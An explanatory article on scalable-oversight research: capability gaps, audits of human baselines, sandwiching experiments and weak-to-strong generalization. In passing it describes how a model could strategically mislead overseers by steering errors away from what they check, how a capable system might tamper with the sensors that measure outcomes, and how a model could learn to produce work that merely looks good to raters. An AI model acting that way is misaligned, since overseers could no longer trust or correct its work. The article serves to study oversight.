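# What "superhuman" means in alignment experiments with weaker overseers

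## What the word "superhuman" leaves open

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at a task. The problem arises because developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on human judgement to train and test them. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers and pick the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer people pick. The overseer is the person or model that judges, labels or corrects the work. The supervised model is the one whose work the overseer judges or whose training the overseer guides.

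This arrangement works as long as the overseer can tell good work from bad. An overseer who cannot follow a mathematical proof can still choose the more convincing of two, but training will then reward proofs that look convincing, whether or not they are correct. The errors that remain are those the overseer could not see. The problem continues after training, because the person using the finished model has no better way to check the next proof.

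*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". This wording is more modest than "superhuman". A system could outperform people on most of the skills that one task needs and still fail at many other things, and "potentially" includes systems whose advantage nobody has yet established. The paper considers two situations, one in which a model has knowledge or abilities that people lack and one in which it is trying to mislead them.

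To find out whether an oversight method works, somebody has to judge the results, and the judge is usually a person too. This is difficult because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out, the tasks that call for scalable oversight are by definition tasks on which people struggle to evaluate performance. In 2022, experiments also lacked the right kind of system to supervise, since no system yet broadly exceeded human abilities, according to Bowman and his co-authors.

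Experimenters get around both obstacles by making the overseer weaker. They recruit people without the relevant training, limit their time, hide a text from them, or have a small model supervise a large one. They keep the correct answers, called the ground truth, from the overseer and use them to grade the overseer's decisions afterwards. In sandwiching, a design that Ajeya Cotra proposed and Bowman and colleagues adopted, the model is more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who check the outcome.

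The non-experts are then in roughly the position that everyone might be in with a more capable system, except that the experiment has an answer key. *Foundational Challenges* raises the practical question of what a human overseer should do when a system trained with scalable oversight appears to be misbehaving. The system may have gone wrong, or it may have done something sensible that the overseer doesn't understand. Experimenters can check the answer key to find out which, but there may be no key for a system that really is beyond its overseers.

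### Five kinds of gap

A stand-in reproduces some difference in ability between overseer and supervised model, a capability gap, and that difference can consist of several things.

The simplest meaning of "superhuman" is greater skill than humans at one task. A club player facing a chess program can see the whole board, knows every rule and can think for an hour, but still cannot tell why the program's move is better than the alternative.

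A model can also exceed its overseers in breadth, even if it is worse than each of them in their own field. A doctor can correct it on blood pressure and an accountant can correct it on tax, but neither can check a whole plan for opening a clinic, which depends on both.

A system can also be superhuman in how quickly or cheaply it works, and the two often go together. A competent programmer could review any one of a thousand files that a coding system writes overnight, but not all of them by morning, and her employer might not pay for the weeks it would take.

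When the gap is in knowledge, the overseer lacks only a fact or a document. For example, someone who has not read a novel cannot tell whether a summary of it is faithful, but could after spending a weekend reading the novel.

Finally, strategic ability is skill at planning around what somebody else will do. An embezzler who has worked out which invoices an auditor samples can avoid detection by keeping the false ones out of the sample, even if the auditor is a much better accountant. A model that misled its overseers on purpose would be using this kind of ability.

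These kinds of gap call for different remedies, so the choice of stand-in matters. An employer can hire more reviewers to handle volume, and an experimenter who has hidden a text from a judge can close the gap by showing it. But nobody can give a club player the chess program's judgement of a position. A method that helps people who lack information might also help people who lack skill, but that needs separate evidence. Real cases will also mix these gaps. A system that works fast across many fields can exceed its overseer in speed, breadth and knowledge at once.

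The philosopher Nick Bostrom has drawn related distinctions for systems well beyond any now in use. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". This definition specifies both whom the system must outperform and in how many fields, so a chess program does not qualify however well it plays. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, summarised in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at work that divides into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, without necessarily being faster or better at the work people can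 do.

*Collective superintelligence*, a wiki entry by Leo and Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, reserves the term for systems whose overall performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. This would seem to exclude existing companies and universities.

Bostrom says each form has a different "direct reach", meaning the tasks at which it is especially good. In the reading guide's example, a person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. Bostrom adds that any of the forms could eventually produce the others, so their indirect reach is the same. The forms differ more for an overseer, who could in principle follow every step a speed superintelligence took, given enough years, but might never be able to follow a quality superintelligence.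 The three forms also don't cover two of the gaps above, since an overseer can lack a document or be outmanoeuvred even when the other party isn't a superintelligence.

### What a model can do and what it shows

The measured size of a gap of any kind depends on how the experimenters prompt the model. The same model may fail a question asked on its own but succeed when the prompt includes a few worked examples. A model's latent ability is what it could do if its knowledge and skill were fully drawn out, rather than what it shows by default. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to use an ability it already has.

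Bowman and colleagues build their definitions on this difference. They call a model capable of a task if some small-to-moderate intervention can make it perform well, such as a prompt with examples or fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on a moderate amount of good data. The reasoning is that an intervention this small could not have taught the skill, so the model must already have had most of it. They call a model misaligned if it is capable in this sense but still does badly when simply asked. The term covers both a model that conceals what it knows and one that has merely not been asked in the right way, so it does not imply bad intent.

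The paper's example, taken from Cotra, is medical advice. A language model has absorbed far more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also outdated research, debunked research and much amateur medicine from social media. By default, there is no reason to expect its answers to reflect the best of this material. The challenge is for a group of people with no clinical training, and no access to clinicians or medical books, to get the model to give only sound advice. They might ask each question in many ways and keep the answers that stay the same and come with reasonable-sounding evidence. The paper suggests this as a first attempt that may well fail in places, since a widespread medical myth would presumably pass such a test.

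"The model is better than its overseer" can mean that the model scores higher on a test or that it has learned more. A model might score below a layperson on a plain test and still have learned more than the layperson will ever know. This case is in some ways more awkward for the overseer, who has to recognise the useful knowledge without being able to check it.

The definition is also harder to apply when a task is beyond every expert. Testing for capability by fine-tuning requires good task data, which in practice means correct answers, and without experts to write them, experimenters would often have none. Prompting could then establish only a lower bound on the model's latent ability, because failed prompts, however many, don't show that the model can do no better.

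### Better than whom, and at what price

Calling a system "superhuman" also requires specifying whom it has to outperform. The comparison could be with average adults, trained experts, the single best individual or everyone alive, and the same system may be superhuman compared with some of these but not others.

In chess, the strongest programs are now superhuman whichever group of humans they are compared with. Players have Elo ratings, which are scores fitted to their wins and losses. A serious amateur is rated about 1500, the best human player 2837, and the strongest programs about 3700. This was less clear in 1997, when Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, had an estimated rating of only about 2850, roughly level with the best human player.

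CheXNet, a 2017 program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, is a harder case. It did better than three of the four radiologists it was compared with. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the program was better at this task than almost everybody alive, but it was not better than the best radiologist in the test. With a sample this small, replacing one radiologist could have changed the result to four out of four or two out of four.

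For oversight, the relevant group is narrower than any of these and includes only whoever will do the checking. There may be no gap in skill if the fourth radiologist reviews the program's readings, but there is a large one if a family doctor does, even though the program is the same.

Whether a model counts as superhuman can depend on price as much as on which people it is compared with. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported how OpenAI's model o3 did on 100 unpublished puzzles. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 75.7%. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% and used about 172 times as much computation. The model was the same in both runs, so part of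 what looks like ability here comes from the amount of computation. On accuracy alone, o3 beat the average crowdworker in both settings. Crowdworkers average about 64% on the separate public evaluation set, where o3 scored 82.8% with six attempts and 91.5% with 1,024.

On any of the available estimates, o3 at its best cost hundreds or thousands of times as much per puzzle as a person. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a puzzle, while the usual figure for o3 is about $3,000. That figure derives from a cost cited in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. Multiplying by 172 to scale up to the best setting gives about $2,900. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task* later reported a revision to about ten times the first figure. ARC Prize now lists $4,560,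 which it recalculated in December 2025 using the price of a related model.

The machines' cost disadvantage did not last. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at about $0.49 a puzzle, close to o3's score in the cheaper setting. In 2026 ARC Prize verified that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at $0.52 a puzzle, about a tenth of the human fee. The claim that machines could match people on these puzzles, but not economically, was therefore right in December 2024 and wrong within about a year.

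Accuracy and price don't fully describe a system's performance. ARC Prize noted that o3 failed about 9% of the public puzzles even at full expense, although people find them straightforward. Researchers call this uneven mix of strengths and weaknesses a jagged profile. For ARC-AGI-3, a later test made of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover, ARC Prize also counts actions. The designers had expected that a machine might need far more exploration than a person to solve an environment. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that once frontier systems have grasped how an environment works, they generally finish within the human range of actions. A system could use few actions and still be expensive to run, or the reverse.

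### Two audits of the human baseline

Researchers who name a comparison group must also measure it, and they have often put far less work into measuring the people than into measuring the machines. Two groups checked earlier comparisons and found faults in them. Newer systems have long since overtaken the ones in those comparisons, but the same faults could recur in any comparison between people and machines.

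*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Declerck and colleagues, 2023) examines tests of language understanding, chiefly SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks with a public ranking. The best specialised systems had passed the human score on six of the ten tasks, and humans ranked eighth overall. But on seven of the tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions, while the systems answered all of them. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score of 89.0% came from 100 of the 3,245 questions. The best of the leading systems scored 3.4 percentage points higher, which is close to the standard error of about three points for a score near 89% on 100 questions.

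The people who set the human scores also worked under poor and uneven conditions. Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others, and for some tasks nobody recorded it. Some scores came from a majority vote among several workers, which can raise the score, while another was an average of individual results. Language researchers mostly hired crowdworkers and treated their score as the human level, whereas Deep Blue was matched against Kasparov, the world chess champion.

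Some answers in the key were wrong. One passage reported that an art collector had died at the age of 81, but the key listed "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" as correct and "81" as incorrect. A careful reader loses marks on a question like that, but a system trained on thousands of similar items may not, because it can learn the habits of whoever wrote the key. In one task, statements tended to be marked false if the passage put "don't think" in front of them, though not thinking that something is true is different from thinking it is false.

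The auditors also ran a small trial at a conference in Copenhagen. They asked 25 participants whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, using six pairs from one of the SuperGLUE tasks. On three of the six, the majority disagreed with the answer key. This is weak evidence about the whole dataset, because the sample was small and the organisers had picked the pairs. But an earlier study of SuperGLUE's predecessor had a similar result. When Nangia and Bowman kept only the items on which all five annotators agreed, the comparison shifted by more than three points on average in favour of the humans. Tedeschi and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence of superhuman performance on these tests, and no good evidence against it either, since nobody had run the comparison properly.

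The second audit concerned video games. From 2015, researchers tested learning programs on several dozen Atari games and reported scores on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human baseline. Rainbow, a leading program, had a median score of about 200% across the games. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) described the baseline as a beginner's. They placed the human world records, available for 58 of the games, on the same scale, and the median record was about 4,400%.

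They then rescaled the scores so that random play gets 0% and the world record gets 100%. If *a* is the program's score in a game, *r* the score of random play and *w* the world record, the new score is 100 × (*a* − *r*) / (*w* − *r*). On this scale, their own improved program, Rainbow-IQN, had a median score of 3.13%. It beat the record in four of 58 games.

World records are also an extreme choice. A list of 58 records combines the best anyone has done at each game, and a person who held one of them might do badly at most of the others. Records are the right comparison for showing that a machine outperforms everyone, but if beginners were going to supervise it, their scores would be the ones to use. Toromanoff and colleagues objected to using a beginner's score to claim that a machine is better than everyone.

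They also found a problem with the time limits. Earlier studies had stopped each game after five or thirty minutes, whereas players had set the records over several hours. In easy games, where the program never loses, the score grows with the time allowed, so a thirty-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute one. Rainbow-IQN beat no records under a five-minute limit, one under a thirty-minute limit, and four when the researchers let it play longer.

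## People who know less than the model: sandwiching experiments

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed that alignment researchers practise on existing models that were, or could become, better than some people at a particular task. She called these models narrowly superhuman. Her main example, which Bowman and colleagues later borrowed, was health advice from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI had released in 2020. GPT-3's answers to some prompts suggested that it could apply what it had learned about illness. Cotra thought it could probably give a sick person better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook would.

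By default, GPT-3 didn't give the best medical advice it could. Training had made it good at continuing text the way people on the internet would, so it was likely to answer a question about a rash as a random forum user might. Cotra asked how people who understood less about illness than GPT-3 could get its best advice, and how they would know when they had got it.

"Superhuman" has a modest meaning here, since Cotra required only that a model be better than some sizeable group of people, such as the users of a forum or the workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Doctors still gave better advice than GPT-3. No one had shown that GPT-3 could do better than the forum users either, but Cotra suspected it could, based on the text it was trained on and how it responded to certain prompts.

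Cotra contrasted GPT-3 with AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. Training AlphaGo Zero doesn't require a human judge, because the rules determine who has won. She was interested in what she called fuzzy tasks, which have no such automatic score, like giving advice, summarising research or telling stories. Developers normally train a model for these tasks on people's examples and judgements, which becomes a problem if the model could do better than the people.

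### Better at the task, or better informed?

The researcher Abram Demski doubted that "narrowly" was the right word. He asked which subjects would not qualify if GPT-3 was narrowly superhuman at medical advice, since it had also been trained on more text about mechanics, chemistry and politics than the average person reads. It might contain more knowledge than the average person has about almost everything, and seem less capable only because it imitated ordinary writers.

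Demski also described the opposite possibility. GPT-3 might have learned just enough about medicine to sound like the people who write about it, mixing good advice with nonsense, and nothing inside the model would separate the two. Clever questioning would then achieve little. Somebody would have to supply the correct medical information from outside, and Cotra's project would fail. Demski guessed that the truth lay between these two possibilities.

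Cotra agreed that the term was awkward. She said she meant using some people to align a model in an area where the model is better at the task than they are. The same model might give better medical advice and write better horror stories than Mechanical Turk workers, but give worse advice than doctors and write worse stories than horror writers. She had considered "partially superhuman" as an alternative, but she wanted to keep "superhuman" in the name because the main appeal of the work was that it felt like practice for researchers' eventual goal of supervising models more capable than nearly everyone at nearly everything. Demski replied that it would be better to find the right description first and then ask whether the work was good practice.

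Demski suggested a different condition, that the model has enough information to do better, regardless of how good its default answers are. Cotra accepted part of this. She had in mind models that researchers strongly suspected could do better than people, whether or not they already did. But she thought "information" fitted advice more naturally than writing stories or solving programming puzzles. She preferred to say that she was looking for tasks on which a model did poorly mainly because it was misaligned, rather than because it lacked the ability. Demski liked this version better.

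Both versions are hard to test, because a model that fails on some prompts might still do better on others. According to Cotra, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was also concerned with how anyone could tell whether they had extracted everything the model knew.

Cotra also had a stricter definition, under which a narrowly superhuman model must be capable of outperforming both its trainers' demonstrations, where they do the task themselves, and their evaluations, where they judge the model's attempts. Demonstrations are much easier to surpass. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Paul Christiano had trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, and its summaries were better than the ones the posters had written, but the workers who rated the summaries could still tell which were good. Cotra said in 2021 that nobody had yet published work on a model that met the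 stricter definition. Only that definition describes a failure of oversight, because people who can't do a task as well as a model may still be able to judge its attempts.

### How a sandwich works

An experiment on models like these needs someone who can tell whether the overseers succeeded. In Cotra's sandwiching setup, experts do this, and researchers look for ways to help non-experts reach the same judgements.

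One of her examples is translation between English and French. Researchers first train a model on translations and corrections from people who are fluent in both languages. This model serves as a reference for what good supervision can achieve. The researchers then start over with people who are fluent in English but know little or no French, though they might have a dictionary. These overseers can ask the model to explain its choices in simpler terms, divide the work among many people, or train other models to help. They stop when they are convinced that their own model translates well. The fluent speakers then compare it with the reference model.

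Bowman and colleagues describe two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep working until they are satisfied. In the outer loop, researchers learn from the experts whether the non-experts were right to be satisfied, change the method, and run the inner loop again. They aim to find a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because people supervising a system more capable than any expert would have no outer loop.

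This is also why experts must stay out of the non-experts' training run. If experts contributed any French, they would be giving help that overseers of a more capable system could not get, and the experiment would overstate how well people manage without it. Bowman and colleagues exclude even material that experts have already written. John Wentworth, a researcher who commented on Cotra's proposal, also wanted no expert data anywhere in the training process. He argued that if researchers judge a project only by human approval, the most likely outcome is a model whose work looks good to its supervisors without being good. Cotra endorsed excluding expert data as a major goal.

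Wentworth doubted that non-experts would do well under these rules. Cotra thought it was too early to say, because few people had worked on the problem and it could be anywhere from fairly easy to very hard. Wentworth replied that very similar problems already provided a great deal of evidence. He gave the example of a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. She doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know what she wants. People have had this problem for centuries, yet Wentworth expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would still usually get a much better contract. Rohin Shah, another researcher, suggested that the owner might do as well as the expert if she could study the relevant law for a year. That would be impractical in ordinary business, but he saw some hope of using AI to reproduce the benefit of the extra thinking.

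The analogy is not exact, because an overseer can wipe a language model's memory and ask the same question again to see whether the answer changes, which an owner cannot do with her lawyer. Participants in the first sandwiching experiment often repeated questions this way.

### The 2022 experiment

Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and existing answer keys replaced the experts. These changes made the experiment quick to run but restricted it to multiple-choice questions, which are not fuzzy in Cotra's sense.

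The company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each of two tasks, and paid them at least $20 an hour with no bonus for correct answers. The model was an Anthropic chat assistant with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each participant first answered 100 questions with the assistant's help, then a different 100 without it or web search. They could question the assistant however they liked and restart the conversation at any time. After they chose an answer to each question and stated their confidence in it, the interface showed the correct answer.

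The first task used MMLU, a collection of questions drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams. The second used QuALITY, a dataset of 6,737 questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read a whole passage and write questions that a reader could not answer by skimming. They gave each question to five people who had only 45 seconds with the text. On half the questions, most of the five chose the wrong answer. With unlimited time, the majority vote of three readers was correct on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions.

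Reading one of the stories takes 15 to 30 minutes. Bowman and colleagues gave participants five minutes, while the assistant had the full text. Other researchers have since used the same stories for debates in which the judge cannot see the text at all.

The results, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY, five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2 | 48.6 |
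| Four people alone, by vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, with the best prompting tried | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model (average) | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Four people with the model, by vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The votes gave more weight to confident answers. In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, a scoring model trained on human preferences selected one version, and the first model used that version to answer. On MMLU, the prompt also contained five questions with their answers.

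On both tasks, a person working with the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best score on its own. They also outscored a person working alone by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY. A score of about 76% on 100 questions has a standard error of roughly four points, so the ten-point lead is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

### What separated the people from the model

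On MMLU, the participants mainly lacked specialised facts, which the model often had. They came to trust it on facts but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning, so each made up for some of the other's weaknesses.

However, the MMLU test only weakly met the conditions for sandwiching. Asked directly, the model got the same score as the average participant. It outscored individuals only with better prompting, and even then it did no better than four unassisted people voting together. Nobody had measured the expert level either. The 90% is what the creators of MMLU assumed a committee of experts would score, and as far as Bowman and colleagues knew, nobody had previously tested people on the questions.

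On QuALITY, the gap came from a time limit. The model could process the whole story, but the experimenters didn't give participants enough time to finish it. Readers with enough time were far better than the model. The non-experts in this sandwich differed from the "experts" mainly in having less time.

The participants' best strategies also differed between the tasks. On QuALITY, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then searched the story for it, which let them check the answer in the time they had. Even a paraphrase could help if it mentioned something distinctive to search for, such as a radium gun. They found the model less reliable on questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details.

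An MMLU question comes with no text to search, so the participants asked the model for definitions and specific facts before showing it the whole question, since seeing its answer first could bias them. They also turned each of the four options into a separate true-or-false question, restarted the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions. This method can expose an answer the model gives inconsistently, but it would miss a mistake the model repeats every time.

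The most worrying result is the participants' overconfidence. With the model's help, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The group vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions, but only 81% of those answers were correct, so about 16 were wrong. On QuALITY, votes at maximum confidence were correct 88% of the time. In some cases, participants had accepted a false claim because it sounded plausible and they knew too little to check it. An overseer without an answer key would have to rely on this kind of confidence to decide what to trust.

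Bowman and colleagues also left out the results of one participant in each group. Without help, one had scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, both better than the model's best result on the same task. The researchers thought that one was exceptionally good at trivia and the other at speed-reading, but could not entirely rule out cheating. Leaving them out made sense, because a person who outperforms the model is not a weaker overseer. But it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Five minutes were enough for the speed-reader, so the time limit did not create the gap that it created for the others.

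The experiment also departed from the design by showing participants the correct answer after each question. This taught them little about the subject matter, and their accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. But it let them find out which strategies worked, and people supervising a system beyond their own ability would have to judge whether a strategy was reliable without that feedback. Bowman and colleagues showed that existing datasets could support this kind of experiment, and that people could use an unreliable assistant to do better than it did alone. They did not claim that simply talking to a model would be enough to oversee more capable ones. On both tasks, the assistant was superhuman only in comparison with people who lacked particular facts or enough time.

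### Models in the human roles

Sandwiching experiments with people are slow. Setting one up usually takes several weeks, a single question can occupy a participant for tens of minutes, and researchers may need many rounds of piloting before the instructions work. Bowman therefore considered replacing the non-expert with a deliberately weakened language model, an approach he called artificial sandwiching. Answer keys often replace the experts already, so such an experiment may need no people at all, and researchers could test a new method in hours.

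In one of his examples, a model that can read only a short text has to answer questions about a long one. It can question a second model that can read the whole text, but it is told that the second model is not always trustworthy.

The stand-in has to be too weak to solve the task alone but good enough to make a serious attempt at the overseer's job. The two models also need some conflict, which is harder to arrange. If they differ only in ability, the weaker model should just copy the stronger one's answer, and the experiment would not test oversight. Debate avoids this problem because the experimenters can instruct a strong model to argue for the wrong answer. Bowman was less sure how to create a conflict for other methods, and expected a warning in the prompt to be a fragile solution.

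One reader suggested an experiment in which a weak chess program takes advice from a strong one, which recommends a random move with probability *p* and its best move otherwise. Experimenters could set the adviser's reliability by choosing *p*, from 0 for an expert to 1 for a useless adviser. Bowman was not sure that coping with noisy advice was a problem specific to alignment. Random blunders also differ from deception, because a deceptive adviser would choose errors that its client was likely to miss. The same reader suggested a closer imitation of deception, in which the adviser is trained to lose subtly by recommending moves that look harmless to a weak player but that a strong player would recognise as disastrous.

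Another reader pointed out that the overseer also knows what result is wanted and has to convey this to the model. In the health example, a patient may care more about staying alert at work than about getting rid of every symptom. A weak model playing the patient would need a goal that the strong model had not seen, for instance one given in a hidden prompt.

Even with these additions, artificial sandwiching measures a gap between two models. A small model may fall for different arguments than a person would. Bowman wrote that the method cannot teach us, among other things, about the particular ways people and models misunderstand each other. He saw it as a fast way to test ideas before trying them on people. Anthropic also uses weak models in place of humans to supervise stronger models in experiments.

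### When the experts no longer stand above the model

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and on some kinds of question they have become hard to find. In 2023 Rein and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. The specialists designed the questions so that non-specialists could not find the answers by searching the web.

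According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who held or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65% of questions correctly, or 74% after discounting errors they recognised in retrospect. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they had unrestricted web access and spent an average of more than half an hour per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The non-experts could look up almost any fact, so much of the remaining gap presumably came from the experts' trained ability to see which facts matter and how to combine them.

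When GPQA came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39%, slightly ahead of the skilled non-experts and well behind the specialists, as sandwiching requires. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% for the model of that name and between 92.6% and 95.3% for five other recent models.

The 96% is not directly comparable with the experts' 65% because it comes from GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Diamond includes a question only if both of the experts who tested it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not. Those experts therefore have a perfect score on Diamond by design, so their score can't serve as a baseline. A fair comparison would need new experts to answer the same 198 questions. The model missed only about eight of them, so the new experts could not score much higher, and some of those eight could be mistakes in the answer key.

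An experimenter could still give a layperson GPT-6 Astra and a set of GPQA questions, and grade the answers with the key. But the layperson would do best to copy the model's answers, as the weak model would in an artificial sandwich without any conflict. Someone with no training in physics who overruled GPT-6 Astra would replace a right answer with a wrong one more often than the reverse. In 2022, by contrast, people added about ten points to the best score of the model they were using.

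The answer key is still useful because the question writers could start from a result they knew and build a question around it, an advantage the test takers lacked. Researchers can also restore the sandwiching setup by using an older model, instructing a strong model to mislead, or finding harder tasks on which experts still outperform the model. If a task has no answer key and no expert better than the model, nobody can check the model's answers.

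Cotra had considered this problem in 2021, using the example of a model that picks stocks better than any analyst. She suggested, among other things, having professional analysts train one copy of the model and ordinary people train another, with both groups using the same AI tools and methods to improve their judgement. If the tools and methods work as intended, individual expertise should hardly matter and the two copies should behave alike. This would be encouraging, but the shared tools could still have introduced the same error into both copies.

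She also suggested using hindsight. A year later, anyone can look up which stocks rose, so researchers could train a comparison model on those outcomes and check whether people's judgements had drawn out as much of the model's ability. This provides ground truth without an expert, but only for tasks whose results eventually become clear. Cotra thought it reasonable for research but was wary of relying on outcomes to train superhuman models, because a sufficiently capable system might interfere with the cameras and sensors used to measure those outcomes.

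Her third and more speculative idea was to look inside the model for signs of whether it was doing its best. She proposed developing tools for this on AlphaGo Zero first, where professional Go players could test the tools by seeing whether they learned anything new about the game.

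## A smaller model as the supervisor: weak-to-strong generalization

In Bowman's artificial sandwiching, the weaker model can question the stronger one before choosing an answer. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) studies a setup without this conversation. A small model labels a set of examples, a large model trains on those labels, and the researchers test whether the large model outperforms the small one. It usually does, and this effect is now called weak-to-strong generalization.

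The arrangement imitates training on human feedback. Burns and colleagues imagine a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code. The people rating it could not reliably tell whether the code was safe to run. A model trained on their ratings might learn to judge code as they do, including their mistakes, or it might learn what they were trying to judge and apply its own, better understanding of code.

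The second outcome is possible because the large model already knows a lot. If it can write complicated code, it presumably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case the supervisor doesn't have to teach it a skill. The labels only have to elicit what the model knows by indicating which knowledge the task calls for.

The experiment has three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers to a task. This is the weak supervisor. It then answers questions it has not seen, and its answers, right or wrong, become the weak labels.
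2. They fine-tune a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone.
3. They fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers. Its score is the ceiling, and stands for the large model's latent ability at the task.

The supervisor is weaker because it was pretrained with less compute, meaning that less calculation went into its first and longest round of training. The models all shared GPT-4's general design and training data, but the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The supervisors were small models of this kind, some of which performed at about GPT-2's level. Later papers often describe the experiment loosely as GPT-2 supervising GPT-4.

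This setup only requires the student to be better than the supervisor, so neither model has to be superhuman. GPT-4 was better than the smaller models in its family at tasks that people could also do.

Compute is a convenient measure because researchers know it exactly and can vary it while keeping the rest of the design fixed. But a person has no pretraining compute, so it can't measure the gap between a person and a future model. Burns and colleagues still use it in discussing their plans, where they suggest that researchers might assume, for example, that the first models able to automate alignment research will require bridging a gap of at most four orders of magnitude. They say this assumption still needs checking. Their experiments covered larger gaps, but all of them lay between small models and GPT-4, and the results might differ for a gap of the same size that starts from human ability.

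### The share of the gap that the student recovers

Burns and colleagues summarise each result in one number, the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

Here "weak" is the supervisor's score, "weak-to-strong" is the student's score after training on the weak labels, and "ceiling" is the score of the large model trained on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling model, so the PGR is 0.5. The PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

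Because PGR is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the gap was. Suppose the supervisor scores 78%, the student 79.5% and the ceiling model 80%. The PGR is 0.75, higher than in the first example, although the student gained 1.5 points instead of 10. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score near 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, almost as large as the student's gain. Using the same questions for all three models reduces the noise in the comparison, but a high PGR across a narrow gap still deserves less confidence than a lower one across a wide gap.

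PGR also depends on an answer key, and Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none would exist for tasks people cannot evaluate. They also checked their students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, which risks favouring methods that happen to suit these tests. To limit this risk, they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until late in the project.

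### Language tasks, chess and human preferences

The researchers ran the experiment on three kinds of task. For the first, they took 22 public datasets of language questions, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the mood of a tweet, and converted them to yes-or-no form. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a supervisor at GPT-2's level. Larger students recovered a larger share, and so did students with larger supervisors.

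They improved on this by changing the student's training target. The target for each question, originally the supervisor's label, became a weighted average of that label and the student's current answer rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on their own answer rises to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. At that weight, if the supervisor puts the chance of "yes" at 60% but the student leans towards "no", the target is 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0, or a 15% chance of "yes", so training strengthens the student's disagreement.

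This auxiliary confidence loss, as Burns and colleagues call it, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student. It brought GPT-4 close to GPT-3.5's performance on these tasks. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. The method assumes that when the two models disagree confidently, the student is usually right. It would equally strengthen a student's confident mistakes, or a view that the supervisor had good reason to correct.

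Some of these datasets belong to SuperGLUE, and Tedeschi and colleagues found errors in its answer keys. If the ceiling model learns to reproduce those errors, the ceiling rises, and a student that hasn't learned them gets a lower PGR.

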